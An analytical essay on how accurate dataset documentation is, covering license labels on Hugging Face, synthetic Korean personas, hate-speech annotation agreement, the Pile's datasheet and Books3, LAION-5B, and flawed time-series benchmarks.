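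In *Permissive-Washing*, published in February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether datasets labeled with permissive licenses included the license itself. The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licenses allow almost any use but require anyone who redistributes the material to include the license text and copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets labeled with one of these licenses, 979 (96.5%) lacked the full license text, and 23 had both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications with the same licenses, 92% included the text.

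The difference probably comes from how the websites are designed. GitHub users expect a license file in every project, while Hugging Face uploaders enter the license as a line of metadata in the dataset card. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the license text, it is unclear what the label permits, and that later users who want to comply have no notice to pass on. But the 96.5% is not an error rate, because a creator who selects "MIT" has made their wishes fairly clear even if they forgot to attach the text. Most developers would be far better off with such a dataset than with one whose MIT label came from someone else's code.

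The broadest study is the group's *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), which traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. One of the models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labeled Apache 2.0 and used by 1,656 applications. Its publishers list 21 training datasets. A developer would not guess from the label that nine of these have no declared license and three have share-alike terms.

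Of all the chains, 62.3% include at least one dataset, model or application with no declared license. This measure is broad because it includes chains where only the application lacks a license. In 39% of chains, a component with no declared license leads to one with a definite license, which is closer to what "laundering" suggests. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite license was trained on a dataset without one, so clarifying the terms of a few hundred datasets at most would fix much of the problem.

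Researchers disagree about what a missing license means for people who want to use a dataset. Jewitt and colleagues hold that the creator keeps full copyright, so nobody else has permission to use the dataset. Mahari and colleagues argue that a creator who attached no license has imposed no conditions, and that developers can often treat the dataset as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt and colleagues' view is closer to the default rule in copyright law as Mahari and colleagues themselves describe it.

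In the chains where everything had a declared license, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Each category of license that imposes obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for instance, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains. The contrast is less informative than it looks, because 91% of the application licenses in the group's 2025 study were permissive. If developers ignored the datasets' terms completely and chose their usual license, permissive terms would still appear to survive about nine times in ten.

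The low survival rates are better evidence that restrictions get lost, but a changed label does not prove that anyone broke the law. Courts have not settled whether a trained model is a derivative of its training data. If it isn't, a share-alike clause on a dataset may not extend to the model. The figures do show that a developer cannot learn a dataset's terms from the license on an application or model built with it.

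These findings cover only the small part of the field where tracing is possible. Of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 7.1% declared any training data. Jewitt and colleagues do not know whether the publishers of those models are more or less careful about licenses than other publishers. Counts of dataset use are almost certainly too low. The July study found 1,695 applications whose models declare BookCorpus, which has no declared license and includes hundreds of books whose authors forbade redistribution. That count leaves out any applications whose models use BookCorpus without declaring it.

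## Datasheets and dataset cards checked against their data

BookCorpus had no datasheet until outsiders wrote one, and a license is a single line on a dataset card. Four other datasets came with longer documents, written by their creators, that cover sources, labeling, copyright or harmful content. Outsiders have since checked some of these claims against the data, and readers can check others with simple arithmetic.

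### Matching totals and wrong combinations

In April 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of one million invented Korean adults. Each has an age, sex, region, education and occupation, plus short written descriptions. Researchers use such personas in place of survey respondents and to test language models. On the dataset card, NVIDIA lists Korea's official statistics service and the Supreme Court's records of first names among its sources.

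A dataset can match the official total for every trait and still get the combinations wrong. For example, in a town of 100 men and 100 women, where half the people are welders and half are nurses, a dataset could match all four totals but list the wrong number of female welders.

| | Real town | Synthetic town |
|---|---|---|
| Male welders | 90 | 50 |
| Female welders | 10 | 50 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 50 |
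| Female nurses | 90 | 50 |

Both towns have 100 men, 100 women, 100 welders and 100 nurses, but a poll of the synthetic welders would include five times as many women as it should.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, looked for this problem in the Korean personas. Bae measured how strongly traits are linked using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the traits are unrelated) to 1 (one trait determines the other). In the example, V is 0.8 for the real town and 0 for the synthetic one. Bae divided V in the personas by V in an outside reference and flagged any ratio below 0.7.

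Most of the totals for single attributes were close to the official figures. The shares for sex and age almost matched, and the share living in each province was off by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Education was less accurate, with the share of people holding bachelor's degrees 7.1 percentage points too high. Results for combinations of attributes were mixed.

| Combination | V in the dataset | V in the reference | Ratio |
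|---|---|---|---|
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Sex, age and being in the labor force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

Korean men have to do military service, usually when they are young, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. In the dataset, the share is 1.1% for men aged 19 to 25 and higher for men in their early thirties. The difference in age bands is far too small to explain the gap.

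The result for sex and occupation is less certain. Bae sorted 2,120 job titles into official categories and, after reviewing 757 of them by hand, got a ratio of 0.71 to 0.73, just above the cutoff, which is itself a rule of thumb. The underlying shares are better evidence because they hardly changed. Women make up 29% of plant and machine operators in the dataset under either sorting, compared with 10% in the official figures.

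A dataset can also have a passing ratio despite a large error, because Cramér's V measures only how strongly two variables are related. The labor force test passed, yet 61% of the dataset's men aged 19 to 29 are in the labor force, against 45% in reality. Bae attributes part of the gap to having counted job seekers as outside the labor force, but including them would raise the dataset's figure and widen the gap for young men.

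None of this makes the card false. NVIDIA states on it that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, and that "interaction effects are not modelled". A statistician could have predicted the trouble with occupations from that sentence, but many users will take the list of official sources as assurance that the personas resemble Koreans. The warning also covers only occupation, so it would not have alerted anyone to the missing conscripts. Bae proposes that a card should state, for each official source, which totals the creators sampled and whether anyone validated the combinations.

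### Agreement in the whole dataset and in Kenya

XTREMESPEECH is a collection of 20,297 hostile social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) had local fact-checkers gather the passages and label each one derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. They also published a data statement, which is similar to a datasheet but designed for language data. The August 2026 audit *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* rates the collection's documentation as exemplary, apart from the weak agreement it found in the Kenyan part.

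The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa. Two people who label passages at random will sometimes choose the same label, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Maronikolakis and colleagues published the observed agreement and kappa for each country. The chance agreement can be calculated from those two numbers.

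| | Observed agreement | Implied chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 86% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Germany | 68% | 51% | 0.35 |
| India | 40% | 32% | 0.11 |
| Kenya | 58% | 52% | 0.13 |
| Whole dataset | 63% | 52% | 0.23 |

The Brazilian fact-checkers agreed most often but have the lowest kappa. About 93% of the Brazilian passages are labeled "derogatory", so two people who nearly always choose that label will nearly always match by chance. The German result raises the kappa for the whole dataset to 0.23, which is higher than the kappa for any of the other three countries. A developer who relied on that overall figure while building a filter for Kenya would expect more consistent labels than the Kenyan passages have.

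Still, Maronikolakis and colleagues disclose the problem, describing the overall scores as low and printing the country figures in an appendix. The data statement omits agreement figures rather than misstating them. The researchers make one questionable claim, calling the Kenyan scores "acceptable" and the Indian scores low even though the two countries' kappas are almost the same. They may have been referring to another measure, on which Kenya scores 0.47 and India 0.19.

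The audit has a similar weakness. It uses the Kenyan figure, 0.13, as evidence about Swahili, but only 405 of the 5,181 Kenyan passages are entirely in Swahili, and more than half are entirely in English. It also reports 0.13 as the weakest agreement it found. Agreement was lower in Brazil and India, but the audit covered only Hausa, Swahili and French. The Kenyan figure is also an average across labels. The fact-checkers matched on 57% of dangerous passages, the best result for that label in any country, and on 12% of exclusionary ones.

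The audit argues that the scores are low because the categories do not match distinctions that local people make. Maronikolakis and colleagues point out that they collected no neutral posts, which are easier to label, so only the hard decisions remained. Both explanations could be true. In Kenya, the two fact-checkers disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, large ethnic groups then in power, counted as minorities, and the team had to create a new category for them.

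The audit also found papers that did not match the released data. The paper on TukaBench, a set of prompts for testing whether models can be persuaded to give harmful answers, describes 986 items in Hausa, but the release contained 300. NaijaOffens described 17,150 labeled tweets in a data folder that did not exist. Of the 25 language portions the audit examined, 19 had no published agreement figure of their own.

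### What the Pile's datasheet disclosed

The volunteer research group EleutherAI built the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, for training language models. The paper that introduced it, *The Pile* (2021), promised a datasheet and a data statement. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) answers the standard datasheet questions, often source by source.

"Datasheet for the Pile" is unusually frank about Books3, one of the dataset's 22 sources. It traces the 196,640 books to Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and describes them as "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works". It argues that the use is fair use under American law, advises anyone in doubt to see a lawyer, and explains how to rebuild the Pile without any given component. It also claims that the data is so heavily processed that no copyrighted text survives in its original form.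 That is a poor defense for whole books, since removing the formatting leaves the sentences intact.

The same part of the datasheet lists the Pile's license as MIT, the label under which Books3 also circulated. The label could not give anyone permission to copy the books, because the people who applied it did not hold the rights. A company that read only the license field would have formed a very different impression from one that also read the answer on copyright.

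The datasheet is less reliable on routine facts:

- Biderman and colleagues put the total at 211,043,181 documents before weighting, which means before repeating some sources to give them more influence. Their own counts for the 22 sources add up to 146,340,699. The sizes in gigabytes do add up to the stated total, so the larger document count may include the repeated copies.
- They date all data collection to before September 1, 2020, but their Hacker News comments run to September 20.
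- Two answers still contain the placeholder "[date]".
- They answer "Not applicable" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, which includes 517,401 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.
- They repeat that the original BookCorpus has 11,038 books by unpublished authors, while citing Bandy and Vincent, who had shown both details to be wrong.

The BookCorpus error is the most discouraging because the people writing the datasheet already knew of the paper that contained the correction.

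### Whether candor changed anyone's conduct

Developers used Books3 despite the datasheet's frank answers about it. Jewitt and colleagues list Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on it, and both appeared in 2023, about a year after the datasheet. Books3 remained available until later that year, when the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group that represents rights holders and could threaten legal action, forced its withdrawal.

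Some users became more careful. Hyak's *The Pile*, a help page for a university computing cluster, lists a copy of the dataset with the copyrighted content removed. It is unclear whether the datasheet, the withdrawal or the lawsuits prompted this. The page still refers users to the MIT License.

The largest of those lawsuits to settle is Bartz v. Anthropic, which authors brought against the developer of the Claude models. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a federal court accepted the training itself as fair use, but not the company's acquisition and storage of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which the court approved in July 2026. The settlement appears to concern copies from two other pirate libraries, not Books3, so the payment was not for using the Pile. But the origin of the copies was decisive in the court's reasoning, and datasheets are meant to record where data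 came from.

A company's lawyers therefore have a good reason to prefer a vague answer. Meta's disclosures are consistent with this: it named Books3 in its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, but five months later described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Competition between companies could explain the change equally well, so it is weak evidence for the effect of legal risk. Silence also gives limited protection, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. Still, legal risk discourages honest datasheets, because they give authors evidence they would otherwise have to sue to get.

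### A general warning about harmful images

The datasheet for LAION-5B shows that a candid disclosure can still be too general. The German nonprofit LAION released the dataset in 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Its creators acknowledged in the datasheet that the collection included sexually explicit, racist and otherwise disturbing material, and they supplied automated tags to help users filter out pornography.

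In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. It found more than 3,000 suspected entries, largely by comparing images with databases of known material, and outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024.

The datasheet's answer was true, but it did not distinguish images that might upset a viewer from images that are illegal to possess. Readers could not have determined whether the dataset contained illegal images by inspecting a sample, because the suspected entries amount to roughly one in two million and looking for such images without legal authority is a crime in many countries. The creators were better placed to find them before release, because methods of matching images against known abuse material already existed.

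### Training data summaries required by law

Two laws now require some documentation even from developers who keep their data secret. Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on an official template, including the main datasets and the largest websites they copied from. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level description of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources or owners, approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI and Anthropic published short pages in response to the California law that mostly describe sources by broad type. Outsiders can check little of this. A website owner can search server logs for a company's crawler, and researchers can test whether a model shows signs of having memorized a text, but neither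 method can confirm the reported size of a dataset or show that a list of sources is complete. These summaries may fill gaps in documentation without giving anyone a way to measure their accuracy.

### How typical these cases are

Documents like these mostly get attention because something was wrong with them. Bae chose a dataset whose weak point was stated on its card, in a country with unusually detailed official statistics. *Language-Specific Gaps* found its datasets by following citations and searching for particular topics. Four cases chosen in this way show that each kind of error occurs, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for datasheets. The checks also found much that was accurate, including half of Bae's combinations and the total size of the Pile's components.

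A better study would draw datasheets at random and compare each one with its data. A brief search of preprints since mid-2025 found no such study, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for programs that classify measurements taken over time, so it could not have selected only the bad ones. The title refers to recordings from an experiment on whether changes in airway pressure could reveal that a pig was bleeding. In the archive, the task is instead to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording.

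They judged that 52 of the 128 tasks (41%) do not correspond to any real prediction problem. In 41 datasets, the test data overlaps with the training data or comes from the same sources in a way that spoils the test. In one set of electricity readings, 67 of the 180 test examples are exact copies of training examples. The records for 65 datasets do not identify the people or recording sessions well enough to check for shared sources, so the count of 41 datasets is a minimum.

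The missing records give a kind of omission rate, but the rest of the audit covers how researchers built the tasks. Swelam and colleagues did not score datasheets for accuracy. They note that the archive's curators had openly described its bias toward certain kinds of data, and that researchers kept using its average scores as a general measure of progress.

Large studies of dataset cards have measured omissions, not accuracy. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 cards on Hugging Face and found that 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Jewitt and colleagues cite a finding that 74.7% of the site's datasets have no recognizable license tag. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites other research that found such documents incomplete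 and inconsistent.

Automated scoring has the same limit when it relies on the documentation alone. Winata and colleagues wrote instructions for a language model to judge how carefully a dataset's creators had checked their labels. The model must cite the section of the paper that supports its judgment, so the score is easy to check against the paper, but this doesn't show whether the paper describes the data accurately. A check against the paper would accept TukaBench's 986 Hausa items, because the paper describes them, and only opening the release would reveal that it contains 300.
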